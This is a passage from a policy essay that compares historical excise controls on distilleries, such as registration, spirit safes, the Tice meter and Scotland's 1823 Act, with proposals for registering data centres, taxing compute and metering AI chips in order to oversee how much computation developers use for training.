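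Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such facts without revealing the data, could eventually help. They also say that researchers still need to make the methods for classifying work robust against customers who try to disguise it. The case for verification is therefore weaker than the case for record keeping, because it relies on what the data should make possible, whereas providers already have most of the numbers they would need to keep.

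A provider's total would cover all the work the chips did, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the developer's own figure. If the provider recorded 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the developer declared 0.8 × 10^26, the developer would have to account for the other 0.7 × 10^26. If the developer used three providers, someone would have to add up their totals to get the overall limit.

The bigger difficulty is that the provider and the developer may be the same company. Google and Meta have their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with the companies that supply theirs. Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal. That would settle who has to report, but it would not provide an independent check, because the same company would file both reports. In the fuel system, carriers provided a check on the terminals.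 For a developer with its own data centre, the nearest equivalents are the chip maker and the electricity supplier, which know much less about what the chips were doing.

The 2023 executive order, since revoked, directed the government to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to large domestic customers. Their proposal depends on other countries adopting similar rules, because developers could otherwise train their models elsewhere.

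### Taxes on computing and the records they would create

A tax on part of the computing business could produce a useful record even if its sponsors only wanted revenue. For example, the Biden administration's budget for fiscal year 2024 proposed a 30% tax on the electricity used to mine cryptocurrency, the intensive computation that some digital currencies rely on to process transactions. Congress never enacted it.

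Leahey, a tax lawyer, argued in a Bloomberg Tax column that the IRS could not have administered a tax on the electricity used for cryptocurrency mining. Miners needed no licence, and a power company could see only that a customer was using more electricity. Even a device that recognised appliances from their power use would show only that a computer was working hard, which could mean mining, video editing or generating images with AI. Many miners also worked from home through online pools, which split large tasks among thousands of computers. He suggested instead taxing data centres' electricity, whatever they used it for.

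Representative Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (H.R. 10102), introduced in August 2026, does more or less that. It would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, a report for the tax news service Checkpoint. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average load of about 20 gigawatts.

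The tax would require a count of the electricity each large data centre used. This record would not separate training from inference, but companies might have little reason to falsify it. The invented training run from the previous section used 80 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the tax would be about $1.1 million, while the run itself would cost $160 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. By contrast, Peters estimated that evading federal and state diesel taxes could add 45 cents a gallon to a profit that was normally a few cents. The electricity record would become less trustworthy if a regulator also used it to decide who had crossed a compute threshold, because companies would then gain more from under-reporting than the tax they avoided.

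Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044), introduced on 6 August, would tax tokens at a rate that depends on unemployment. Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, and that its sponsors want to tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. Companies would presumably have to record how many taxable tokens their systems processed. Someone who knew a dense model's size could then roughly estimate its inference compute by counting two operations per parameter for each token, as in the forward pass of training. This would help explain what a company's chips were doing when they were not training.

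But tokens are a bad unit for a tax. Unlike distillers, who are taxed on a gallon of fixed size, developers choose how their models divide text into tokens, so a model that used longer pieces would owe less for the same answer.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposal, in a white paper from the same day, includes a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Receipts are the easiest of the three figures to audit but the least informative about computing. A cloud company's receipts depend on its prices as well as its chip-hours. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre has no customer for that work, so there may be no receipts to count unless the law assigns the work a notional price.

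None of these proposals was close to becoming law when Leddy described them in August. The two House bills had just been introduced, and Wyden was taking comments until the end of the month and planned a discussion draft for the autumn. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, doubted that a specific tax on AI would achieve what its supporters hoped. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, warned that ending tax breaks for American data centres, which Wyden also proposed, could drive investment overseas. That would also make the records less complete, because a US tax on data centres' electricity or receipts produces no figures for data centres abroad.

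## Licensing premises and equipment

A data centre can report its computing only to a regulator that knows it exists. Excise offices had the same problem with stills, so they made it a crime to distil anywhere they had not approved beforehand.

### What a distiller must do before starting

American distillers still work under this system. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, a company may distil, store or process spirits only on the bonded premises of a registered plant. Before starting work, it must apply to register the plant with the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), part of the Treasury, and complete the registration.

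*Registration of a Distilled Spirits Plant and Obtaining a Permit*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires applicants to describe their plant in detail. They must give the boundaries of the land, the size and construction of each building and outdoor tank, and the serial number and capacity of each still. Capacity usually means the most proof gallons the still could produce in 24 hours. Applicants must also describe every step of production, with approximate quantities of materials, and list the positions of the people who hold the keys. A corporation must name its ten largest owners in each class of shares.

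Distillers of industrial alcohol and some others also need an operating permit. TTB can refuse one if the applicant's finances or trade connections suggest it will not obey the law, or if the premises would not protect the revenue. It can revoke the permit over a false statement in the application, or if the plant has been idle for more than two years, which helps keep the list of permit holders current.

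The U.S. Code also requires anyone who has set up a still for making spirits to register it immediately, stating its location, type, capacity, owner and purpose. Having an unregistered still carries a penalty, so an officer who finds one does not have to show that it ever produced spirits.

The bond covers the tax on spirits still in the warehouse. TTB's *Proposed Revision of Distilled Spirits Plant Regulations* (2008) explains that an insurance or bonding company promises to pay if the distiller does not, up to a fixed limit. At the standard rate of $13.50 per proof gallon, the unpaid tax on 100,000 proof gallons is $1.35 million. The U.S. Code exempts some distillers from the bond requirement.

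Registration would be of little use if nobody could check it, so distillers must give officers keys to the plant. The U.S. Code lets officers enter at any hour to examine equipment and take inventory, and they can use force if the distiller refuses to admit them. They can also dig up the ground and break through walls to look for hidden pipes, which could carry spirits away before anyone measured them.

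British distillers had even less privacy in the nineteenth century. The Irish Statute Book's *Spirits Act 1880* required a signed list of every vessel and room, each with a single stated purpose and its own painted number, along with a drawing, model or description of all fixed pipes. A distiller who used a vessel that did not match the list could lose the vessel and be fined £500. He had to give two days' notice before moving a pipe and four hours' notice before each brewing.

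For the officers' convenience, the Act also required a distillery to be within a quarter of a mile of a market town, unless the distiller provided lodgings for the officers in charge at no more than £15 a year. A distiller who annoyed the officers in their lodgings could lose his licence.

### The dispute over home distilling

American law also forbids distilling in a house, or in a shed or yard attached to one. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both, according to *Could you soon make your own moonshine?* (Scribner, 2026). In April 2026, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether Congress could impose this ban.

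The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both held that the power to tax alone could not justify the home distilling ban, because the ban prohibits an activity instead of demanding money. The Sixth Circuit upheld it anyway, as a "necessary and proper" way of collecting the tax. TaxProf Blog's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Home Distilling Ban* (2026) quotes a 1902 precedent that lets Congress regulate the making of taxed goods by any rule "which is not in itself unreasonable". The Fifth Circuit struck the ban down, and the Congressional Research Service describes that ruling as binding on federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas.

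The government appealed. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that Congress adopted the licensing system, including its limits on location, after documenting extensive evasion. The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to hear the case. Its decision could affect how far Congress may go in restricting where a product is made so that it can tax that product. A federal register of data centres would probably rest on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce rather than its power to tax, so it need not depend on the outcome.

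### Did the excise make distilleries bigger?

Drawing up plans, housing officers and waiting for permission to move a pipe burdened a small distillery nearly as much as a large one. This partly supports Ashworth's argument that the excise favoured large, centralised works. He also traces standard casks and enclosed docks to the government's need to see and control taxed goods.

Carvajal agrees with Ashworth that officials shaped how people made things, but wants systematic evidence for the larger claim that this amounted to a coherent economic policy. Steam power and cheaper production, rather than the excise, could also explain at least some of the growth in distilleries, since cotton spinning moved into large mills even though cotton was only lightly taxed.

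Excise rules could also favour smaller equipment. Ireland had 38 large stills in 1802 but only about eight by 1807, according to Connolly (2025), in *The Impact and Consequences of the Excise Act 1823 on Distilling in Ireland*. One reason was that the duty then depended on a still's size, and distillers preferred 500-gallon stills, which they could work quickly. Another was competition from illicit distillers. Connolly writes that the government wanted large distilleries, but its best hope of reducing illicit distilling was to license small ones.

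### Illicit distilling in Scotland

Small producers who cannot meet the terms of a licence may operate without one, as happened in Scotland. Glen (1969), in *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland, 1750-1914*, reports that nobody in Campbeltown took out a still licence between 1797 and 1817, although the surrounding district had hundreds of illicit stills. Across Scotland, the number of licensed distilleries fell from 89 in 1793 to 36 in 1816.

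Illicit distillers avoided tax, and their whisky also tasted better. Licensed Lowland distillers worked their stills as fast as they could to spread the cost of the licence over more whisky, which spoiled the taste. Customers would pay about twice as much for illicit whisky. Fines did little to stop illicit distilling because officials often failed to collect them. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, cites a report from Inverness that officials imposed more than £75,000 in fines in a year and collected barely £3,000.

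The Excise Act of 1823 cut the Scottish duty from about 6 shillings a gallon to a little over 2, and based it on what a distiller actually produced. It set a £10 annual licence fee and allowed stills as small as 40 gallons. According to the Scotch Whisky Association's *The 1823 Excise Act*, it also let distillers store spirits in a warehouse before paying the duty.

| Date | Licensed distilleries in Scotland | Illicit distilling found |
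|---|---|---|
| 1798 | 87 | 859 detections |
| 1816 | 36 | No figure |
| Early 1820s | Over 100 | Up to 14,000 stills seized a year |
| 1824 or 1834 | 260 (in 1833) | 692 detections |
| 1884 | At least 129 | 22 detections |

The trend is clear, but the individual numbers are uncertain. The figure of 14,000 comes from *1823 Excise Act*, a history by the auction house Just Whisky, which also gives 6,278 prosecutions in 1822. Connolly dates the 692 detections to 1824, but that may be a slip for 1834, since such a large fall within a year or two would be very surprising. Detections also depend on how hard officers looked. Glen thinks that in 1798 officers probably missed four or five times as many illicit stills as they found.

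### Which change mattered most?

The lower duty was probably important, because it let licensed distillers charge less without selling at a loss. The same Act set the same duty in Ireland, where the number of licensed distilleries increased from 40 in 1823 to 79 in 1830 and their output rose from 3 million to 8.7 million gallons. Some of that growth came from a larger population and cheaper grain.

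But lower duty cannot be the whole explanation. In the year when Scottish officers made 692 detections, Irish officers made 8,192, and in 1884 the Irish total was still 829. The two countries had the same Act, so something else must explain much of the gap. Glen gives a good deal of credit to revenue boats, soldiers and Scottish landlords, some of whom were willing to evict tenants for illicit distilling. Parliament had also increased the fines in 1822.

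The £10 licence, the most famous part of the Act, was a small part of the cost of becoming legal. *A belated bicentenary*, an article by Bruce-Gardyne in a whisky club's magazine, puts the cost of turning a primitive still into a distillery that met the Act's requirements at about £300. Some illicit distillers managed it. George Smith of Glenlivet, whom Glen calls an inveterate smuggler, took out a licence in November 1824. But Bruce-Gardyne thinks a man with a primitive still in a hut could have made legal whisky only by working for someone richer.

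Many of the people officers were trying to catch could have met the 40-gallon minimum, at least if they resembled Irish illicit distillers, who mostly used stills of 50 to 60 gallons. However, Connolly notes that the Act's encouragement of small distillers followed existing practice in Scotland. Scotland already had more than 100 licensed distilleries by the time of the official inquiry that led to the Act, up from 36 in 1816, so much of the recovery came before the duty fell. Easier terms for small stills may have started it.

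The changes came too close together to tell how much each one contributed. Most likely, cheaper legal whisky and tougher enforcement reinforced each other, because smugglers then had less to gain and more to lose by staying illegal.

### What a register of data centres would contain

A register for AI could borrow most of its entries from the distillery forms.

| Distillery record | Possible data-centre record |
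|---|---|
| Land, buildings and rooms | Address, buildings and halls containing AI chips |
| Serial number and capacity of each still | Type, serial number and peak speed of each chip |
| Maximum daily output | Maximum operations per day |
| Drawing of pipes | Network links between halls and to other sites |
| Owners | Owner, operator and major tenants |
| Production method | Main uses, such as training or inference |
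| Notice of alterations | Notice when chips arrive, move or leave |

The entry for tenants matters because a data centre's owner may not be the developer using it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the AI developer xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to its competitor Anthropic. A register that recorded only the owner would have pointed to xAI rather than Anthropic.

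Inspectors with a right of entry could count the racks and compare a sample of serial numbers with the register. They would not need to see anyone's model or data, though operators would still reasonably worry about security. A bond would be less useful than it is for spirits, since there is no unpaid tax to guarantee. It could cover a fine, but that would matter mainly for operators with few assets.

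Registering only the leading developers' sites would be a mistake. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 10% to 15%. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but used much of their share for work such as recommending content or, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. The rest of the world's AI chips did work such as running smaller developers' language models and generating images.

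Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, and the leading developers' share may well have grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Still, other users and other kinds of work probably accounted for more than half of the world's AI computing power at the time, including much of what Google and Meta owned. Most of those chips were probably in ordinary data centres, whose owners would have little reason to hide them. A register would have to include those sites before a regulator could tell which others were missing.

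### Finding undeclared sites

Honest operators would register. To find the others, a regulator would need records from people who supply or approve data centres.

A regulator looking for unregistered sites could start with electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in the electricity tax example, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts. That requires a large grid connection or a substantial on-site power plant, either of which would normally need applications and permits. Electricity suppliers could send a list of large new connections to the regulator, which could then ask about any address missing from the register. Many would be factories or data centres without AI chips, so the list would be more useful for choosing where to inspect than for proving violations.

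Planning applications, building permits and satellite images could give earlier warning, because they can reveal a large building and its cooling equipment before the chips arrive. They would be less useful if a company installed AI chips in an existing data centre.

Purchase records are closer to what the regulator wants to count. Parliament used them against illicit distillers in 1831. An Act in the Irish Statute Book required still makers to stamp their name and the capacity on each still, admit officers to their workshops, and report any still under 200 gallons within three days of finishing it. The method should work better for AI chips because only a handful of companies make advanced ones, whereas a coppersmith could make a small still.

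Epoch AI's work gives some idea of how accurate these comparisons could be. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Reported spending on cloud computing gave a broadly similar estimate. This agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI disclosed its power capacity voluntarily.

The worldwide figures are less precise. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million to 16 million were operating, depending on how long installation took. The other 4 million to 8 million could have been in transit or waiting for installation, and even 4 million is more than twice OpenAI's total. A regulator that only subtracted registered chips from chips sold would have trouble telling an undeclared site from this ordinary backlog.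 It would also need delivery dates and buyers' names.

### Should small sites have to register?

In Scotland, a still below the legal minimum size could not get a licence, so its owner had to stop distilling or break the law. A minimum size for a data-centre register would instead allow smaller data centres to operate legally without appearing on it.

It makes sense to exempt sites below some minimum size from licensing. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year. A site would need about 8,000 of these chips, drawing some 11 megawatts, to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in a year. A one-megawatt minimum, like the one in Salinas's proposed electricity tax, would exempt sites with up to about 700 chips. A site with 700 chips would take 11 years to reach the American threshold and would fall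 just short of the European threshold of 10^25 operations after one year.

Developers can spread a training run over several sites. If the minimum for declaration applied to each site separately, a large run could use only undeclared sites even if every operator followed the rules. It would be better to apply the minimum to all the chips a company and its affiliates own or rent, so that a large developer had to declare its small sites too.

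Another option is a shorter form for small operators. American law already provides one for small plants that make alcohol for fuel. According to the eCFR, their application includes a diagram of the premises, the capacity of each still, the materials and the security measures. A plant owner who does not own the premises must also provide the landlord's consent for officers to enter. A small data centre could similarly report its address, chips, owner and main tenants without mapping every network link.

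Whichever option a regulator chose, it would probably do better to set the minimum in computing power than in megawatts. Newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity, so a one-megawatt exemption would cover more computing every year.

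## Meters, locks and seals

A register records a still's size, but the duty depends on how much spirit the still produces. Officers could not watch every still day and night, so excise offices tried to keep the spirit inside pipes and vessels that the distiller could not open until someone had measured the spirit.

### The spirit safe

A whisky still produces good spirit only in the middle of a run. The first liquor to come over is harsh and the last is weak and oily, so the distiller keeps the middle part and distils the rest again. To decide when to switch, the distiller has to test the spirit as it runs. The easy way is to hold a glass under the pipe, but a distiller with that access could also take spirit without paying tax on it.

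The spirit safe in a Scottish distillery is a padlocked box of brass and glass on the pipe between the still's condenser and the receiving vessels. The spirit runs through the box in full view. The stillman uses handles on the outside to fill a jar that has a hydrometer floating in it, or to add water and see whether the spirit turns cloudy. Another handle swings the spout from one bowl to the next, and each bowl drains into a different vessel. For generations the excise officer controlled the padlock, so the stillman did his whole job without touching the spirit.

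The safe did not measure how much spirit passed through it, so an officer still had to measure the contents of the receiving vessel. That vessel therefore needed a lock too.

### Who held which key

The U.S. Congress applied the same idea to the whole plant in its 1868 Act. All the spirit had to flow into at least two cisterns, each big enough for a day's output, in a room used for nothing else. The Act required three feet of clear space above each cistern, eighteen inches below it, and enough room for an officer to walk around it. The pipe from the condenser had to be visible along its whole length.

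The distiller ran the still, but a government gauger kept the cistern room under his lock and seal. On the third day, or earlier if the distiller applied, the gauger supervised while the spirit ran into casks. A second official, the storekeeper, had to be present, and the casks then went straight to a warehouse in his charge. A distiller who removed spirit in the storekeeper's absence owed double the tax and a $1,000 penalty. To steal from the cisterns without breaking a lock, a distiller therefore normally had to corrupt two officials. Distillers often did manage to corrupt officials, as a later section describes.

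Furnace doors also had to be lockable, presumably so that officers could prevent unauthorised distilling. The distiller paid for the locks and seals. The Act specified pipe colours: red for mash, blue for weak spirit going back to the still, black for finished spirit and white for water. An inspector could then spot a black pipe running the wrong way without knowing much about distilling.

Unlike a lock, a seal is meant to reveal tampering rather than prevent it. It may be only a strip of paper or a piece of lead that anyone can break, but the officer will see the damage on his next visit. Sealing a vessel is much cheaper than making it impossible to open, but it works only if the officer comes back and the penalty for a broken seal is heavy enough.

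### The Tice meter

Locks and gaugers were expensive, and the gaugers were not always honest, so a machine that recorded the quantity and strength of the spirit as it left the still looked like a good replacement. A history of the National Academy of Sciences (1913) lists an 1866 committee on gauging spirits and preventing fraud. The committee, which included the physicist Joseph Henry, examined eighteen meters and recommended one by Isaac Tice, a New York engineer.

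*Improvement in spirit-meters* (Tice, 1867), a patent granted in December 1867, explains how one version worked. A hopper split the stream from the still between two pipes. One pipe fed a can that tipped and emptied itself whenever it held a certain weight, and a counter recorded each tip. The other fed a cylinder containing a float. Each tip of the can also opened a valve that drained the cylinder.

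When water runs through the machine, the float rises just far enough to touch a toothed wheel, without turning it, by the time the can tips. Spirit is lighter than water, so a larger volume has to flow before the can reaches its tipping weight. The float therefore rises further and turns the wheel, and stronger spirit turns it more. The number of tips gives the weight and the wheel gives the extra volume, which together give the quantity and average strength of the spirit.

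The design is clever but depends on small differences. A given weight of proof spirit takes up only about 7% more space than the same weight of water. If the spirit was 20°F warmer than the temperature for which an officer had set the meter, it would expand by about another 0.7%, according to the Britannica figures mentioned earlier. The extra volume would then be about a tenth too large, and the spirit would seem stronger than it was. The patent describes no temperature correction, though an officer with a thermometer could have made one. A partial blockage in one of the two pipes would cause a similar error.

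According to *Tice v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in its October 1878 term, Congress let the Secretary of the Treasury prescribe meters for distilleries in March 1867, and he adopted Tice's on 18 April. He did so eight months before the patent, so the meter he adopted may have differed from the one the patent describes. His conditions included a test of the first meter.

Congress soon had doubts. On 3 February 1868 it suspended the work and ordered a new commission to join the Academy's in examining meters. Congress apparently meant to choose a meter by statute once the commission had reported, but the Act of July 1868 left the choice to the commissioner of internal revenue, who adopted Tice's meter again on 16 September. By then Tice had finished 117 meters and was making another 36. The commissioner ordered him to continue as fast as possible until he had made 500.

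The commissioner began withdrawing Tice's meters within two years. On 7 June 1870 he dropped the second meter in the system, the "credit" meter, and kept only the "sample" meter and automatic meters adapted to do the same job. If the sample meter set aside some spirit for an officer to test, as its name suggests, he had already given up on measuring strength by machine alone. He abolished Tice's meters altogether on 8 June 1871.

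The Court's opinion doesn't explain what was wrong with the meters. *Whiskey Men Hounded by Tax Collectors* (2019), a post on a blog about the history of the whiskey trade, reports that an expert commission judged them unfavorably after practical tests, and that the Treasury claimed to have found a more accurate meter. This suggests that accuracy was at least part of the problem. Temperature and uneven flow are plausible causes, given the design, but tampering or poor maintenance could also have produced bad readings.

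### Who paid for the failure

The 1868 Act required the distiller to pay for the meter and for the pipes, materials and labour to attach it. Tice's last fourteen and a half sets were worth $25,000. That is about $1,700 per set, equal to the tax on 3,400 proof gallons.

Even if every one of the 500 meters in the commissioner's order was a complete set, they would have cost about $860,000 in total. That makes it hard to believe the figure Mark Twain gave when he called the meter a "ten million dollar swindle". The distillers still had reason to be angry. Adolphus and Julius Nusbaum, liquor dealers in Peoria, Illinois, had paid the local tax collector $1,500 for Tice meters and sued him to get it back. According to *Whiskey Men Hounded by Tax Collectors*, the collector's lawyers argued that the money was Tice's, and the judge dismissed the case.

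Tice's estate also failed when it claimed the $25,000 from the government. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the government had been bound to pay for up to twenty unsold sets if it withdrew the meter. But the commissioner had warned Tice in June 1870 that the government would not be responsible for any he built afterwards, and nobody had shown that the sets in the claim existed by then. The Court rejected the claim even though the commissioner in office when the estate filed it had approved the payment.

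The distillers and the inventor both lost money, and the government, which had chosen the meter twice, did not have to reimburse either. An official who does not have to cover such losses has less reason than he should to find out whether an instrument works before he orders everyone to buy it.

### Brazil's bottling lines

Brazil's drinks industry shows that a metering system can fail even when its meters count well enough. From the late 2000s, the federal tax office required producers of beer, soft drinks and bottled water to install automatic counters on their bottling lines, under a system called SICOBE. Sensors and cameras counted each container and identified its brand and size, and a printer marked it with a code. The equipment sent the data to the tax office, so inspectors no longer had to rely on bottlers' own production figures.

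The national mint ran the system and hired SICPA, a Swiss maker of security inks, to supply it. Producers paid a fee of 3 centavos per container but could deduct it from other federal taxes, so the treasury bore most of the cost, which exceeded a billion reais a year. This was fairer to producers than the Tice meter had been, but it meant the tax office spent a lot of public money counting cheap bottles of water as carefully as beer.

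Brazilian police began investigating bribes linked to the contract in 2015. SICPA agreed in 2021 to pay the Brazilian authorities about 760 million reais, and in 2023 Swiss prosecutors ordered it to pay 81 million francs for failing to prevent bribery in Brazil and two other countries. The tax office had already suspended the counters in December 2016, arguing they cost too much. Brazil's federal audit court later ordered the office to bring them back, but a Supreme Court justice suspended that order in April 2025.

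The bribes concerned who would supply the meters, so more accurate meters would not have prevented them. A compute meter that only one company could supply would carry the same risk.

### Meters for AI chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed or existing mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates how close each is to use, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Ansari bases the ratings on published research rather than new tests, and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree.

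Four of the approaches come closest to a meter.

| Approach | What it measures | Who must be trusted | Readiness, according to Ansari | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre telemetry | Chip-hours, power, network traffic | Data-centre operator or cloud provider | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates | Already collected for billing and maintenance |
| Counters on the chip | Operations, memory use, data transfers | Chip maker, and whoever controls the firmware | Requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
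| Guarantee processor | Operations, plus records of data and training methods | Designer and maker of the processor and its enclosure | Requires R&D | Several years for high physical security |
| Cryptographic training proof | Whether the declared training produced the model | Makers of the logging firmware, and the operator of the checking computers | Requires R&D | No estimate |

**Data-centre telemetry** means the readings operators already take from their equipment. Power use is the simplest of these. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The hypothetical training run from earlier sections, with 37,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, would use about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, almost 350 times as much. Nobody could hide that from the electricity supplier, but power use alone does not show what the chips were doing.

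Researchers have built classifiers, programs that distinguish AI training from other work by its patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in recognising training across ten kinds of model. However, the people running those jobs had no reason to disguise them, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who do. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use either, so a regulator could not yet estimate how many data centres it would wrongly accuse.

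**Counters on the chip** come closer to Tice's idea, because they record work as it happens. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Using them would be cheap, since the hardware already exists. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and software can access them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it. Ansari considers them the weakest design against a determined cheat and suggests using them where companies cooperate.

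A researcher named Petrie has proposed a design that would be much harder to bypass, with thousands of tiny security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the block would switch off the part of the chip it controls, unless it had received a new digitally signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

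A chip that stops when its licensed allowance runs out works like a prepaid gas meter. This arrangement gives whoever issues the licences much more power than a reporting law needs. If a reporting meter records a wrong number, someone can correct it later, but a wrong allowance can shut down the chip.

A **guarantee processor** is a second, smaller processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It counts operations as instructions and data pass through, and signs a record of them. It could also record hashes of the training data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can change the file without changing its hash, so a developer could not secretly swap the data afterwards. If sensors detect a break-in, the processor erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses to disable itself permanently.

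This is the closest equivalent to a spirit safe. The developer can still use the chip, but all the work passes through a box that somebody else has sealed. Its designers, as Ansari quotes them, are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to have weaker security and enforce simpler rules. They recommend basing it on open-source designs so that outsiders can check it. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down, which matters because a developer that lost 10% of its speed to the meter would need more chips or more time for every run.

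Some AI chips already have a related feature, the trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about what it ran. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that the versions on AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, so they could not be used for a large training run. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to get information out of Intel's version for ordinary processors, including by measuring side effects such as timing.

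**A cryptographic training proof** lets an inspector check the developer's account of a run instead of metering the chips. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records which data it used next. In Shavit's version, firmware on the chip hashes these snapshots and stores the hashes or sends them to a server that the inspector trusts. Later, the inspector picks a stretch of the run, repeats the training from one snapshot using the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot closely enough.

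Repeating 1% of the invented run would take 370 chips for 90 days, or about $1.6 million at the rental price used earlier. An inspector could repeat far less and still catch a developer who had made up much of the record. The inspector also needs computers that both sides trust, because the developer will not want to hand over its model and data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a calculation correct without revealing its contents, would remove that need, but they are too slow at this scale.

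The proof covers less than a meter does. It can show that the declared training took place, but a developer could prove one run honestly and do another on chips it never declared. Shavit's plan therefore has inspectors also examine the logs of a sample of chips, which again requires a complete register of chips.

Counters, like the hardware formula, give the chips' total computation without showing what it was used for. A guarantee processor might provide some of that detail, but with ordinary counters a regulator would have to compare the readings with the developer's declared uses, as the next section explains.

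### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Ansari argues that an inspector must be able to tell when someone has opened these devices, but that the devices do not have to be impossible to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same standard when it monitors nuclear material, and the gauger's seal served the same purpose. This is more realistic than trying to keep the owner out, because a company with thousands of chips can take some of them apart at leisure and may eventually find a way past any lock.

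Seals still need inspectors. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could check a random sample of enclosures, which should be enough if opening even one is a serious offence. They would also need a rule for ordinary breakages, because some chips will fail every week in a data centre with tens of thousands of them, and technicians will have to remove them.

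### Would a field trial have saved the Tice meter?

The Treasury made a test of the first Tice meter a condition in 1867, and experts examined the design before the commissioner prescribed it for distillers again. But testing one instrument in its inventor's hands is a poor guide to how hundreds will perform in working distilleries, where the temperature varies, parts wear out and the owner gains from a low reading. The practical tests that seem to have discredited the meter came after distillers had bought it.

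So the case is stronger evidence against mandating a meter before a field trial than against mandating meters at all. Scottish distillers used the officially locked spirit safe for well over a century, which shows that compulsory equipment can last when it is simple and lets people do their jobs. SICOBE is evidence against mandates, because the tax office decided it was not worth the money even though it had worked as a counter for years. A field trial should therefore test cost as well as accuracy.

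There is a reasonable argument for moving faster with AI chips, because waiting for a perfect meter could mean never having one. So few companies make the most advanced chips that a rule binding those companies reaches nearly every new chip. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and that developing meters would take about as long as the concentration will still help. Development and deployment together would take five and a half to eight years, so work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

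But mistakes made in haste would also be harder to undo than they were in 1868. A distiller could remove a bad Tice meter and go back to relying on the gauger. Firmware updates can fix some mistakes in a chip's counter, but a circuit that counts the wrong thing stays in the chip until the owner scraps it.

The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because a government can pay for development and trials now without requiring anyone to install a meter. It could buy a few thousand metered chips, put them in several working data centres and run training jobs whose total operations it has already calculated from the number of parameters and tokens. Comparing the readings with those totals would show how accurate the meters were, and running the same jobs on unmetered chips would show how much the meters slowed training. The government should also pay a separate team to try to cheat the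 meters, with a bonus for every reading it falsifies.

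## Comparing declared use with capacity

Excise offices relied on more than one measurement to assess duty. British officers estimated a distiller's output at three stages of production and charged him on the highest estimate. American officers compared a distiller's returns with the grain he used and the capacity of his plant. A regulator could similarly compare a data centre's declared use with its capacity, which is its number of chips multiplied by the hours available.

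### Three estimates of the same spirit

Whisky begins as wort, a sugary liquid made from grain. Yeast turns the sugar into alcohol, and distillers call the fermented liquid wash. Distilling the wash gives a weak spirit called low wines. A second distillation gives the finished spirit, plus feints, the harsh and weak parts that the distiller sets aside to distil again.

Sugar makes wort denser than water, so the density falls as the yeast consumes the sugar. This fall, called attenuation, shows roughly how much alcohol there is before anyone lights the still. The Spirits Act 1880, in the Irish Statute Book, counted it in degrees, each a thousandth of the density of water. It gave three ways to calculate the taxable spirit:

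- From the wash: one proof gallon per 100 gallons for every five degrees of attenuation.
- From the low wines: the proof gallons they contained, less 5%.
- From the feints and finished spirit: the proof gallons they contained, leaving out feints from an earlier distillation.

The distiller paid duty on the highest of three estimates. Suppose he ferments 10,000 gallons of wort and its density falls from 1,050 degrees to 1,000. At that drop, each 100 gallons counts as ten proof gallons, so the wash estimate is 1,000. The low wines contain 1,100 proof gallons, or 1,045 after the 5% deduction. The feints and spirit come to 1,080, so he pays on that figure because it is the highest.

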